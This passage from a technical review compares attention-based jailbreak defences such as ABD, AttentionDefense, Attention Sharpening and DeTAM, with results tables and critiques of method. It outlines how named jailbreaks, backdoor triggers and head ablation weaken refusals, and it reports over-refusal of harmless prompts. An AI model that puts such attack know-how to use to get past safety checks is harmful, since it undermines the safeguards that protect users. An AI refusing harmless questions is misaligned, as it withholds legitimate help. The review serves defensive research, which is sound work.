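| PAIR | 11.6% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| TAP | 23.5% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
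| DeepInception | 28.1% | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 84.2% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| PAP | 48.2% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| BaitAttack | 65.4% | 4.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| ABA | 97.5% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Average | 44.6% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

ABD has the lowest average attack success rate here and on the two other models. On Llama 2-13B, the average is 45.0% without a defence, 3.2% with Self-Reminder, 1.9% with SafeDecoding and 1.8% with ABD. On Llama 3-8B, it is 42.0% without a defence, 1.4% with Self-Reminder, 1.2% with SafeDecoding and 1.0% with ABD.

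These differences are too small to rank the defences. The test uses a subset of AdvBench with 50 requests, according to the preprint. Nine attacks on 50 requests make 450 cases, so the gap of 0.3 percentage points between SafeDecoding and ABD on Llama 2-7B is only one or two cases. The judge's errors alone could produce that gap. With 50 requests, each success counts for two percentage points, so a rate of 1.3% must come from repeated runs or a larger set, and the paper doesn't specify which. All three defences stop nearly every attack, including the one that only adds a short reminder, and this effect is much larger than the differences between them.

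ABA is the most successful attack on the undefended model, and also against SafeDecoding and ABD. It uses a second language model to nest the harmful request inside harmless tasks, and keeps the versions with the least attention on sensitive words and the highest attention entropy. ABD cuts ABA's success from 97.5% to 4.0%, but this test is less demanding than it appears because ABA raises the same entropy that ABD treats as a warning sign. Self-Reminder, which doesn't use attention, cuts ABA's success almost as much.

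### What the score adds to the warning

The risk score determines only whether the model sees the warning, not how strong the warning is. On jailbreak prompts, ABD should therefore do no better than a simpler system that always adds the same warning, unless the warning sometimes helps the attacker. ABD's small advantage over Self-Reminder more likely comes from its wording, since ABD instructs the model to look for a harmful part, while Self-Reminder only instructs it to behave responsibly.

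Pu and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to add ABD's own warning to every prompt. They also don't report how many of the jailbreak prompts exceeded the threshold.

In the 2025 version, a test of the score's weights gives some indirect evidence. With ABD in place, ABA's success rate against Llama 2-7B stayed at around 4% as β varied from 0 to 10. At β = 0 the score no longer includes conditional entropy, so the defence works about as well without it.

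The preprint reports the same flat result for σ, which multiplies attention entropy in that version. At σ = 0 the score contains no attention entropy, and ABA's success is still about 4%. Each of the two weighted terms turns out to be unnecessary in one version or the other, even though one of them motivated the defence.

One explanation is that any of these measures can recognise ABA prompts, which are unusually long and elaborate. Another is that the threshold is so low that nearly every prompt gets the warning, in which case ABD is Self-Reminder with different wording. Both explanations predict the same attack success, but most harmless prompts would pass without a warning under the first and almost none would under the second.

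Neither version of the paper reports a false alarm rate. The preprint lists Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, for comparing attention on harmless and jailbreak prompts, but it reports results only for attacks. The published version uses no harmless prompts. This is a serious gap, because the score's main potential benefit is avoiding unnecessary warnings for harmless prompts.

A false alarm in ABD does less harm than one in a system that blocks prompts, since the model still gets to answer. But a warning about harmful instructions could make the model refuse a harmless question or answer more cautiously. The robotics study of Self-Reminder shows how to test for this. It compared 17 models' violations and refusals of harmless tasks before and after adding the reminder.

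### Attention entropy on harmless prompts

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing measurements in *TERM*, although they tested their own form of attention entropy, not ABD. They argue that absolute entropy is an unreliable sign of risk because a harmless prompt may spread attention widely, while a short or encoded jailbreak may concentrate it.

One experiment compared harmful requests from three collections with two kinds of harmless prompt, layer by layer, in ten models. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. When the harmless prompts were school mathematics problems, AUROC was high across many layers and close to 1 in some. With ordinary harmless instructions, it was near 0.5 in many layers and below that in some.

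Most of those harmful requests were not disguised as jailbreaks, so the result doesn't apply directly to ABD. It does show how misleading an easy comparison can be. Mathematics problems differ from harmful requests in many ways unrelated to harm, and a score that picks up any of those differences will seem to detect harm very well.

A second experiment is closer to what ABD needs. Dang and colleagues ran 650 jailbreak prompts from seven attacks and 550 harmless prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and OKTest, which test whether models refuse harmless questions that mention something sensitive. They measured attention entropy in one layer of each model and set the threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless calibration prompts would raise an alarm within 32 steps. On the remaining prompts, the false alarm rate was 5.09%.

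| Signal | Caught before the first token | By step 4 | By step 8 | By step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 36.0% | 45.5% | 60.9% | 75.1% |
| Next-token entropy | 4.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 16.0% |

Attention entropy clearly carries information about these attacks, and far more than the model's uncertainty about its next token does. But before the answer begins, it misses almost two thirds of them. Waiting for 32 tokens catches three quarters, by which time the model may have started to give harmful details. (The labels record only that a prompt came from a jailbreak collection, so some of the missed prompts may be ones the model would have refused anyway.)

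The researchers also used the calibration data to decide whether high or low entropy should count as suspicious, whereas ABD assumes it is always high entropy. The choice of direction mattered a lot for another signal in the same experiment, which rises when attention is more spread out during the answer than it was over the prompt. With alarms only for high values, this signal caught almost no jailbreaks. When the researchers chose the direction based on the data, it caught 41.8% before the first token and 77.3% by step 32.

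Dang and colleagues use this signal in a defence called TERM, which intervenes inside the model rather than adding a warning. It compares attention entropy during the answer with its level at the end of the prompt. The longer the difference lasts, the more TERM scales down or even reverses the updates that one layer makes to the token vectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, TERM stopped 97.0% of attacks, and the model refused 1.4% of the harmless XSTest and OKTest prompts. When the researchers removed the comparison with the prompt, the defence still stopped 93.7% of attacks, but the model refused 77.8% of the harmless prompts.

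Averaging over the whole model, as ABD does, may also lose useful information. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compared average attention maps for harmless and jailbreak prompts in three models and found consistent but localised differences. An average over thousands of heads can easily hide such differences.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, found a similar problem with a different kind of entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token at each position in the prompt, estimated from its intermediate layers. The average and variance over a prompt were weak indicators of whether it was harmful, and the trend from one position to the next was much more informative. During harmful prompts, uncertainty tended to fall in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma. These results don't necessarily apply to attention entropy, but they are another reason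 to doubt that always treating high average entropy, or always treating low average entropy, as the warning sign will work everywhere.

### Attention to the system prompt

*AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) uses a classifier to find patterns in individual attention weights. The weights come from a separate small language model, which reads a system prompt (fixed instructions that an operator places before the user's text) followed by the user's prompt. As the small model generates a single token, the method records how much attention each head in the last layer gives to each token of the system prompt.

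With 32 heads and a 20-token system prompt, the method produces 640 weights. It standardises them within each head and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Because the system prompt never changes, the number of weights stays the same however long the user prompt is.

This design avoids two of ABD's difficulties. It needs only one token from the small model, so it can finish before the main model starts to answer. It also doesn't need the main model's attention weights, so a company using a closed model could run the detector itself.

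Siska and Sankaran trained the classifier on 1,400 jailbreak prompts from TrustLLM, a safety benchmark, and 4,500 harmless prompts that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia text. They tested it on 269 known jailbreaks collected from forums and social media, 577 novel ones, and 2,000 harmless questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real information-seeking queries. A system of several language models generated the novel jailbreaks, starting from categories of the known ones. Neither set of jailbreaks was in the training data, so "known" here means publicly known.

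The researchers set each detector's threshold so that more than 99% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, then compared F1 scores. The first three detectors below use the same kind of classifier but apply it to the text itself, represented as word counts or embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). The GPT-4 detectors ask GPT-4 whether a prompt is an attack.

| Detector | F1 on known jailbreaks | F1 on novel jailbreaks |
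|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sentence Transformer embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI ada-2 embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 with safety training | 0.99 | 0.97 |

An F1 of 0.86 at this precision means AttentionDefense catches about three quarters of the jailbreaks. It matches the best embeddings on known jailbreaks and does better on novel ones, where the ada-2 classifier catches only about half. GPT-4 with safety training catches about 95%, so the case for AttentionDefense is mainly that it needs less compute. Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters, and the paper puts GPT-4 at hundreds of times that size.

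The harmless test prompts are a weakness. They are short factual queries from Natural Questions, such as the age of an actress, whereas many jailbreaks are long passages of role-play or instructions. A detector could therefore separate the two by style or length without detecting the attack itself. Standardising the weights within each head may remove the simplest effect of length, a uniform drop in attention to the system prompt, but not every difference in pattern. Long harmless stories, or the sensitive-sounding questions in XSTest, would be a much better test. The paper also compares several system prompts on the novel jailbreaks and seems to report the best result on those same jailbreaks, so its figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

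High precision in this test also doesn't guarantee high precision in use, because more than a fifth of the prompts in the comparison with novel jailbreaks were attacks. Catching three quarters of the 577 novel jailbreaks with more than 99% precision allows about four false alarms among the 2,000 harmless questions, or 0.2%. Suppose only one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 prompts, a detector with those rates would catch about 76 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 200 harmless prompts, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be real. That might be acceptable if an alarm triggers a warning or a second check by a larger model, but less so if it blocks the user.

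The choice of small model also matters a great deal. Phi-3.5-mini is newer and larger than Phi-2 and has had safety training, yet its attention is much less useful. On the novel jailbreaks, Phi-3.5-mini refused or deflected 41% of the time and Phi-2 only 8%, so the signal in Phi-2 can't depend on the model being good at refusing. For high precision, a system prompt instruction to refuse attempts to override other instructions mattered more than one forbidding harmful content. The classifier may therefore be detecting attempts to take control of the model more than requests for something dangerous, and a jailbreak that simply tells a story might not produce the same pattern.

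## Can changing how the model weighs the words of a prompt restore refusals?

A defence that changes attention weights directly can run on every prompt, without first deciding whether the prompt is an attack. Hu and colleagues do this with Attention Sharpening, which concentrates attention on the words that already receive the most. Li, Jiang and Wei's more targeted defence, DeTAM (2025), looks for the words that state what the user really wants and raises the attention on them in selected heads. Both methods are meant to reverse attention slipping, the loss of attention on the harmful request during a jailbreak.

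### Attention Sharpening

While the model writes its answer, each head divides its attention between the prompt and the part of the answer that already exists. Attention Sharpening keeps the prompt's total share fixed and changes only how the prompt's tokens divide it:

new weights = (total attention on the prompt) × softmax(prompt scores / *T*)

The temperature *T* is below 1, so dividing the scores by it widens the gaps between them. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes scores of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0. The weights change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

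Raising each weight to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that their total is unchanged has exactly the same effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares the weights, and one of 0.2 raises them to the fifth power. Hu and colleagues found that temperatures between 0.2 and 0.4, which change the weights considerably, generally gave the best compromise between safety and the quality of ordinary answers.

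Sharpening gives more attention to the token that already has the most. The harmful request therefore gains attention in heads where it ranks first, but it can lose attention where it ranks second, as the middle token does in this example when its share falls from 0.24 to 0.12. Attention slipping makes the second case more likely, since by the end of a GCG attack on Gemma 2 the request had lost about 70% of its attention in the median head. Sharpening could therefore reduce attention to the request in many heads, contrary to its stated aim.

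Attention sinks make this worse if the formula includes them. Suppose the opening marker is a sink with a weight of 0.80 and a token of the request has a weight of 0.03, a ratio of about 27 to 1. At a temperature of 0.4, the ratio becomes about 3,700 to 1, and the head gives the request almost no weight. The paper defines the input as including the chat template, which would normally contain the marker, but it also describes the method as rescaling attention on the user's prompt, so it is unclear whether the formula includes the sink.

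Hu and colleagues expect sharpening to help even if it favours the jailbreak text, because a model that misses what the attacker wants may leave the harmful content out of its answer. For example, a model asked to play a character who explains how to make a weapon might play the character without giving the instructions.

That outcome protects the public as well as a refusal does, but it happens because the model misunderstands the prompt. The same can happen with a harmless prompt if an important detail ranks second in most attention heads. The paper reports how many answers were harmful but not how many of the rest were refusals, so its results don't show whether sharpening mostly restores refusals or mostly makes the model misunderstand prompts.

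### The static test of Attention Sharpening

Hu and colleagues compared Attention Sharpening with SmoothLLM and Token Highlighter, the two defences whose effect on attention they had also measured. SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues proposed in 2023, relies on small changes disrupting attack text more easily than ordinary language. In this test, it replaced random characters in 20 copies of each prompt and combined the model's answers. Token Highlighter, an earlier defence by Hu, Chen and Ho, uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to weaken. Here it halved the vectors of a quarter of the tokens.

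The researchers made jailbreak prompts for 100 AdvBench requests with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, and kept the prompts that succeeded. They used the HarmBench classifier to assess the defended models' replies. They measured utility with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 ordinary instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the win rate.

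| Model | No defence | Attention Sharpening | Token Highlighter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% / 79.5% | 75% / 78.1% | 76% / 79.1% | 64% / 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% / 79.1% | 53% / 76.0% | 64% / 80.5% | 26% / 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 86.8% | 47% / 84.4% | 28% / 84.6% | 9% / 67.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% / 87.1% | 28% / 84.4% | 25% / 87.4% | 17% / 71.7% |
| Average | 100% / 83.2% | 51% / 80.7% | 48% / 82.9% | 29% / 66.1% |

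Attention Sharpening stops about half of these attacks and lowers the win rate by 2.5 points. Three quarters of the jailbreak prompts still work on Mistral.

The starting rate is 100% because the researchers chose prompts that had already succeeded. The models' word choices were partly random, so a prompt that succeeded once might fail on a second try even without a defence. The researchers don't report rerunning the prompts on the undefended models, so some of the fall to 51% could be chance. This affects all three defences alike, so it doesn't distort the comparison between them.

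Token Highlighter does slightly better than Attention Sharpening on both measures. Attention Sharpening stops clearly more attacks only on Qwen2.5, where its win rate is 4.5 points lower, and it does much worse on Llama 3.1. Its main advantage is that it adds no extra runs of the model. Token Highlighter needs one additional forward pass, one backward pass and, by the paper's estimate, about twice the GPU memory, while SmoothLLM has to run the model 20 times.

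The comparison with SmoothLLM is less conclusive than it looks. Hu and colleagues tried to match the attack success rates of the other two defences to that of Attention Sharpening, but even the mildest SmoothLLM setting they tried, which changed 12.5% of the prompt, blocked many more attacks than Attention Sharpening did at its chosen temperatures. SmoothLLM clearly does a lot of damage to ordinary answers at this setting. A milder setting would damage fewer words and let more attacks through, so it is unclear whether SmoothLLM would still have a lower win rate at an attack success rate of 51%.

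SmoothLLM's effectiveness also depends heavily on the type of attack. In tests by Li and colleagues on Llama 2 7B, it reduced GCG's success rate from 14% to 4%, as measured by keyword matching. But DeepInception's rate only fell from 49% to 48%, and ReNeLLM's rose from 71% to 73%. A few wrong characters can break an optimised suffix without changing the meaning of a story.

Results on a larger closed model fit this explanation. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) tested SmoothLLM on GPT-4o-mini against AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP and a fourth attack that also rewrites prompts repeatedly. SmoothLLM lowered the share of replies flagged by a safety classifier, averaged over the four attacks, only from 68% to 57%.

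*Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) describes a system that builds on sharpening and token weakening. It finds the tokens most important to the jailbreak and weakens their internal activations in chosen layers. Simple classifiers at every layer then classify the request as harmful or harmless, and the system sends harmful requests down a guarded path. Changing attention helps the classifiers recognise harmful requests, so the defence doesn't have to rely on the model refusing by itself.

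### How DeTAM chooses attention heads

Attention Sharpening cannot distinguish a harmful request from the text around it. DeTAM is designed to do this, and it adjusts only the attention heads that seem to matter for refusals.

To find these heads, Li and colleagues collect jailbreak prompts that the model refused and others that it answered. For each head and prompt, they compute

*S* = (attention on the request − attention on the attack text) / (attention on the request)

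Both quantities are averages per token, so a long attack text doesn't count for more just because it is long. If a head gives the average request token a weight of 0.02 and the average attack token 0.01, *S* is 0.5. If the two weights swap, *S* is −1.

The head's sensitivity is its average *S* over refused prompts minus its average *S* over answered ones. A head that averages 0.5 on refused prompts and −1 on answered ones would have a sensitivity of 1.5, meaning it attends much more to the request, relative to the attack text, when the model refuses.

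The paper gives contradictory rules for selecting heads by their sensitivity. When describing the method, it selects heads with sensitivity below −α, where α is a small threshold, and predicts that most heads will have negative values. In the later analysis, it describes the selected heads as those above +α and finds that these are far more common than heads below −α.

The second rule fits the purpose of the defence. A strongly positive sensitivity means that attention on the request goes together with refusal, so raising that attention might bring refusals back. The first rule would pick heads that attend more to the attack text when the model refuses. That rule makes sense only if the refused prompts' average is instead subtracted from the answered prompts' average. The most likely explanation is that the sign changed between drafts.

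Other features of the score could affect which heads it selects. *S* cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. If a head gives the request almost no weight, say 0.0001 against 0.01 for the attack text, *S* is −99, and a single prompt like that can dominate the average. The refused and answered prompts may also come from different attacks. If most refused prompts had GCG suffixes and most answered ones used stories, a head could score highly just because it processes gibberish and stories differently. As a control, Li and colleagues compared two groups of answered prompts, which helps rule out random variation but not a difference between attacks.

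They also looked at how the wording of the system prompt affects the five most sensitive heads. On the same jailbreak prompts, these heads gave the harmful request much less attention under a system prompt for a "helpful" assistant than under one for a "safe" assistant. This suggests that an instruction can shift attention in the same direction as DeTAM, although it doesn't show that the shift causes a refusal.

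The choice of heads seems to matter, but it is probably not the main factor. In one experiment, Li and colleagues changed the heads in Llama 3 8B that were in the same positions as those they had selected in Llama 2 7B. They attacked Llama 3 8B with RS, which improves a suffix by random search.

| Defence on Llama 3 8B | Success rate of RS |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| PAT, which puts optimised text before the prompt | 16% |
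| DeTAM with heads selected at random | 22% |
| DeTAM with heads selected in Llama 2 | 4% |

Even with randomly chosen heads, DeTAM achieved about four fifths of the total reduction. Most of the effect in this test must therefore come from finding the request and raising the attention on it, while choosing the heads carefully adds a smaller but useful reduction.

It is also surprising that the selection works in another model. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but they were trained separately, and nothing in training forces heads in the same position to serve the same function. The layer may matter more than the exact head. If the selected heads are mostly in certain layers, they could beat a random selection from the whole model. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would test this.

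*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general objection to methods that choose heads before deciding how to change them. The best heads may depend on the kind and strength of the change. DeTAM selects heads by how their attention differs between refused and answered prompts, which is not quite the same as how much altering them would change the model's answer.

### How DeTAM raises attention on the request

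When a new prompt arrives, DeTAM first prompts a language model to identify the user's core intention in no more than 20 tokens, with a warning that users may conceal what they want. Llama 2 was not good enough at this task on its own, so Li and colleagues gave it three worked examples. DeTAM then raises the attention on the corresponding words in the original prompt, but only while the model generates its first few tokens, because refusals usually appear within the first five.

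A model may paraphrase the prompt when it states the intention. The paper mentions a step that locates the relevant passage but doesn't explain how the system matches a paraphrase to it.

A more serious problem is that the DeTAM preprint's formula for raising attention has no effect with a standard attention mask. The mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, usually by adding 0 to the scores where attention is allowed and minus infinity where it isn't. The formula multiplies some of the mask's entries by a factor β, which the preprint sets to 5, but multiplying 0 or minus infinity by 5 leaves it unchanged.

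The formula also applies the factor to the request's rows of the mask. In the usual notation, a row holds the scores that one token gives to all the others, so these rows control what the request attends to. Raising attention to the request means changing its columns. Adding a constant to all the allowed entries in a row would have no effect, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

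The reported results can't come from the formula as printed, so the software must have done something else. Two possibilities fit the description in words, but they differ greatly in strength. The earlier example, with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, shows the difference if the request is again the second token.

| What the software might do | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|
| Apply the printed formula | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
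| Multiply the request's weight by 5, then rescale | 0.34, 0.62, 0.05 |
| Add 5 to the request's score before the softmax | 0.02, 0.98, 0.00 |

Adding 5 to a score multiplies the weight by about 148 before rescaling, so almost all of the head's attention would go to the request. In the preprint, the request's positions are "amplified by β" and normalisation then reduces the weights of the other tokens, which sounds more like multiplying by 5. The tested values of β also start at 1, the natural starting point for a multiplier because it leaves the weights unchanged. Neither clue is decisive, and the abstract of the conference version by Li and colleagues mentions only reallocating attention towards the user's core intention, which fits both possibilities.

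Anyone reproducing DeTAM would have to settle this first. The results below show how some version of the method performed, but not how strong a change it needs.

### DeTAM's results on jailbreak prompts

Li and colleagues tested DeTAM on Llama 2 7B and on Vicuna 13B, a version of Llama 2 without specific safety training. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and five attacks: GCG, DeepInception, ReNeLLM, RS and DSN, which optimises a suffix to make refusals less likely. They counted successful attacks by keyword matching and also asked GPT-4o to rate each reply from 1 to 10, counting only a 10 as a success.

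The comparison included Goal Priority, which tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, and BackTranslation, which reconstructs a plain request from the model's answer and checks whether the model would refuse it. Each cell gives the average success rate, measured first by keywords and then by GPT-4o.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% / 31.8% | 81.8% / 61.6% |
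| SmoothLLM | 30.8% / 18.8% | 66.4% / 44.0% |
| BackTranslation | 18.8% / 9.6% | 22.0% / 9.8% |
| Goal Priority | 9.8% / 3.6% | 31.4% / 17.8% |
| SafeDecoding | 1.8% / 1.0% | 11.8% / 7.6% |
| DeTAM | 1.2% / 0.8% | 4.0% / 2.2% |

(The paper gives SmoothLLM's first average on Vicuna as 50.6%, but the five figures behind it average 66.4%.)

DeTAM stops nearly all of these attacks. On Llama 2, it stops only three more of the 500 attacks than SafeDecoding when judged by keywords and one more when judged by GPT-4o, which is far too small a difference to mean anything. SafeDecoding mixes in the word choices of a more cautious copy of the model. On Vicuna, DeTAM stops 39 more attacks than SafeDecoding when judged by keywords and 27 more when judged by GPT-4o. Most of this lead comes from two types of attack, ReNeLLM and DSN. Judged by keywords, SafeDecoding let through 31% of ReNeLLM attacks and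 23% of DSN attacks, while DeTAM let through 6% and 7%. Li and colleagues had to train SafeDecoding's cautious copy of Vicuna themselves because no ready-made one existed, so a better copy might have narrowed the gap.

The evidence that attention plays a causal role comes mostly from adversarial suffixes, but DeTAM also reduced ReNeLLM's success rate on Vicuna from 89% to 6%. This suggests that directing attention to the request can work against a nested scenario too. It doesn't prove that ReNeLLM had succeeded by drawing attention away from the request, because strongly boosting the words of a harmful request might produce a refusal whatever caused the original failure.

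DeTAM also worked on two newer models, although both are small and old by late 2026. This table gives the success rates, measured by keyword matching, of the three attacks the researchers considered most challenging.

| Model and defence | DeepInception | RS | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 22% | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B, PAT | 5% | 16% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B, DeTAM | 0% | 4% | 4% |
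| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 2% | 14% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PAT | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeTAM | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Every model in these tests is a Llama model or derives from one. Attention Sharpening was tested on models from four developers, and its results varied widely between them.

DeTAM was less effective on a more varied set of 200 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection based on tactics people tried on real chatbots. On Llama 2, the attack success rate fell from 18.5% to 10.0% when judged by keywords and from 5.0% to 0.5% when judged by GPT-4o. On Vicuna, it fell from 76.5% to 26.5% by keywords and from 32.0% to 10.5% by GPT-4o.

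More than a quarter of these attacks on Vicuna still got past the keyword check, compared with 4% in the main test. By GPT-4o's ratings, DeTAM and SafeDecoding were both at 10.5%, slightly worse than PAT and Goal Priority, at 8.5% each. DeTAM may have done worse here than in the main test because the selected heads respond best to the kinds of attack used to find them, or because it has more trouble locating the request in these prompts. The researchers don't specify which prompts they used to select the heads, or report how often DeTAM found the right words.

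When the researchers lowered the threshold α on Llama 2 from 0.25 to 0.15, which changed more heads, DSN's success rate fell from 40% to 25%. Both figures are higher than DSN's 18% without a defence in the main test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Changing still more heads made the measured success rate rise again, because the model began to produce incoherent text. Keyword matching counts such text as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. The default threshold for Llama 2 is 0.1.

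Li and colleagues also tested DeTAM on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker builds into a model by tampering with its training or weights. When the trigger appears in a prompt, the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse. In a poisoned version of Llama 2, the trigger worked every time without a defence and 8% of the time with DeTAM, while PAT and BackTranslation had no effect. In an altered Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, DeTAM reduced the trigger's success rate from 46% to 11%. The request in such a prompt is in plain view, so DeTAM can find it more easily than in a jailbreak that hides the request in a story.

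### DeTAM's effect on harmless prompts

DeTAM makes Llama 2 refuse many more harmless questions that sound dangerous. On XSTest, false refusals rose from 32.0% to 66.4% (80 to 166 of the 250 prompts).

| Measure on Llama 2 7B | No defence | SafeDecoding | PAT | DeTAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals on XSTest | 32.0% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 66.4% |
| False refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench | 92.3% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 85.7% |
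| Prompts with every instruction followed, strict scoring | 29.4% | 22.2% | 26.1% | 26.6% |
| Prompts with every instruction followed, lenient scoring | 39.0% | 30.7% | 32.5% | 33.8% |

Li and colleagues emphasise that DeTAM preserves utility better than SafeDecoding and PAT, and it does in every row. But a system that refuses two thirds of these harmless questions would be very annoying to use. On OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, DeTAM reduced false refusals, although the undefended model refused so many that there was little room for an increase.

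The way DeTAM identifies the user's request could explain part of the rise on XSTest. Its instruction suggests that the user may have a hidden intention, so the model may find one where none exists. Even when the model correctly identifies the request, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, DeTAM then gives extra attention to the phrase that sounds most alarming.

These tests cover only Llama 2, which already refused too much, and not Vicuna, where DeTAM had its clearest lead over other defences. According to the paper, changing more heads damages a model's writing, particularly in models without safety training, such as Vicuna. The safety gain on Vicuna may therefore have a drawback that these tests miss.

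### When DeTAM boosts the wrong words

Attention Sharpening favours the tokens that already receive the most attention, regardless of their content. DeTAM can increase attention to a request that other tokens outweigh, but only if it correctly identifies the request. Li and colleagues did not test what happens when it selects the wrong words.

Boosting the wrong token could be worse than having no defence. Suppose the first of the three tokens belongs to the cover story, the second is the harmful request, and DeTAM boosts the first by mistake. If it multiplies the first token's weight by 5 and rescales, that weight rises to 0.91 and the request's weight falls from 0.24 to 0.07. If it adds 5 to the first token's score instead, the request's weight falls to about 0.002. The model might then comply more readily, or it might lose track of the request and write a harmless answer, as Hu and colleagues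 suggest for Attention Sharpening.

Such mistakes are plausible because the language model that looks for the intention is given the same misleading prompt as the model it protects. A jailbreak that spreads the request over several parts of a story may also contain no single passage to find. A useful experiment would boost attention to the words of the request, to randomly chosen words and to words from the cover story in turn, keeping everything else the same. It would show how much DeTAM depends on finding the request and whether extra attention to the request causes refusals.

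Another good comparison would be a simpler defence that finds the harmful request, gives it to the model without the jailbreak text, and checks whether the model refuses. Safety-trained models refuse most plain harmful requests, so this check might stop many of the same attacks without access to attention weights. It would take an additional run of the model, but DeTAM's search for the intention already roughly doubles the running time. Li and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for the search, or having the main model state the intention before it answers, but they tested neither.

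BackTranslation is close to this simpler defence and did much worse than DeTAM, but it has to infer the request from the model's answer. Kaneko and colleagues trained a small model to recover the plain request from a jailbreak prompt, then trained it further to write versions that the target model would refuse. Across the four attacks on GPT-4o-mini, this rewriting reduced the share of flagged replies from 68% to 43%, compared with 57% for SmoothLLM. Continuing to train the rewriter during use reduced the rate for AutoDAN further, from 40% to 23%. These figures come from different models and attacks than DeTAM's, so they don't show which approach is better. A fair comparison would take the same located request and test both raising the model's attention to it and sending it as a separate prompt.

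## Does rescaling whole attention heads work better than reweighting words?

Attention Sharpening and DeTAM change how an attention head divides its attention among the words of a prompt. Other defences keep those attention weights and change the head's output, usually by strengthening or weakening all of it. AttentionSwitch, one such defence by Obidov and colleagues, does very well on static tests. But those tests don't include DeTAM, so it is still unclear whether rescaling heads works better than reweighting words.

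### Where a head looks and how much its output counts

In the earlier example, a head gives the jailbreak text a weight of 0.60 and the harmful request 0.05, and their value vectors are equally large. Reweighting could move much of the 0.60 to the request, but rescaling multiplies the head's whole output by one number. A factor of 0.2 reduces the two contributions to 0.12 and 0.01, so the jailbreak text still outweighs the request by 12 to 1.

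Rescaling can therefore weaken a head that attends mostly to the jailbreak text, or strengthen one that has detected signs of harm, but it can't redirect that head's attention to the request. Its advantage is that it doesn't need to locate the request, which is the step DeTAM can get wrong.

This distinction holds only within a single head. Rescaling a head changes the token vectors that later layers receive. Those layers compute their queries and keys from these vectors, so their attention weights can change too.

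*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of change directly, although it aimed to break refusals rather than restore them. For each harmful request, the researchers looked for the head whose removal most changed the model's response. They either flattened the head's attention, so it attended equally to every token so far, or shrank its output to almost nothing.

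Flattening a head consistently did more damage than shrinking it. With one head flattened, Llama 2 7B went from answering 4% of harmful requests to answering 64%, and Vicuna 7B went from 27% to 55%. Which tokens these heads attend to therefore seems to matter a great deal for refusals. But flattening may also be more disruptive because a flattened head still adds an average of all the value vectors, including those of tokens it would normally give almost no weight, whereas a shrunken head contributes almost nothing. The result also doesn't show which method is better at repairing a refusal that a jailbreak has suppressed.

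### Blending in the output of a refusal

*Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention* (Arai, Shibahara and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that replaces part of an attention head's output with the output the head typically produces when the model refuses. On Llama 2 7B, this lowered the average attack success rate from 39.3% to 1.1%. The group's earlier Japanese paper, *LLMのアテンションヘッドに着目したジェイルブレイク攻撃の分析と防御手法の提案* (2025), describes a version of the method in detail.

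To choose the heads, the researchers took 20 successful GCG prompts and the plain requests behind them, which the model had refused. They reran each jailbreak prompt, replaced one head's output with the same head's output on the plain request, and measured how far the probability of "Sure" as the first word fell. The average probability was 0.768 without a replacement. Replacing a single head in layer 4 lowered it by 0.695, while about 93% of heads changed it by less than 0.05 in either direction.

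The defence acts only while the model chooses the first token of its answer. In each selected head, it computes

new output = (1 − λ) × current output + λ × average output on refused prompts

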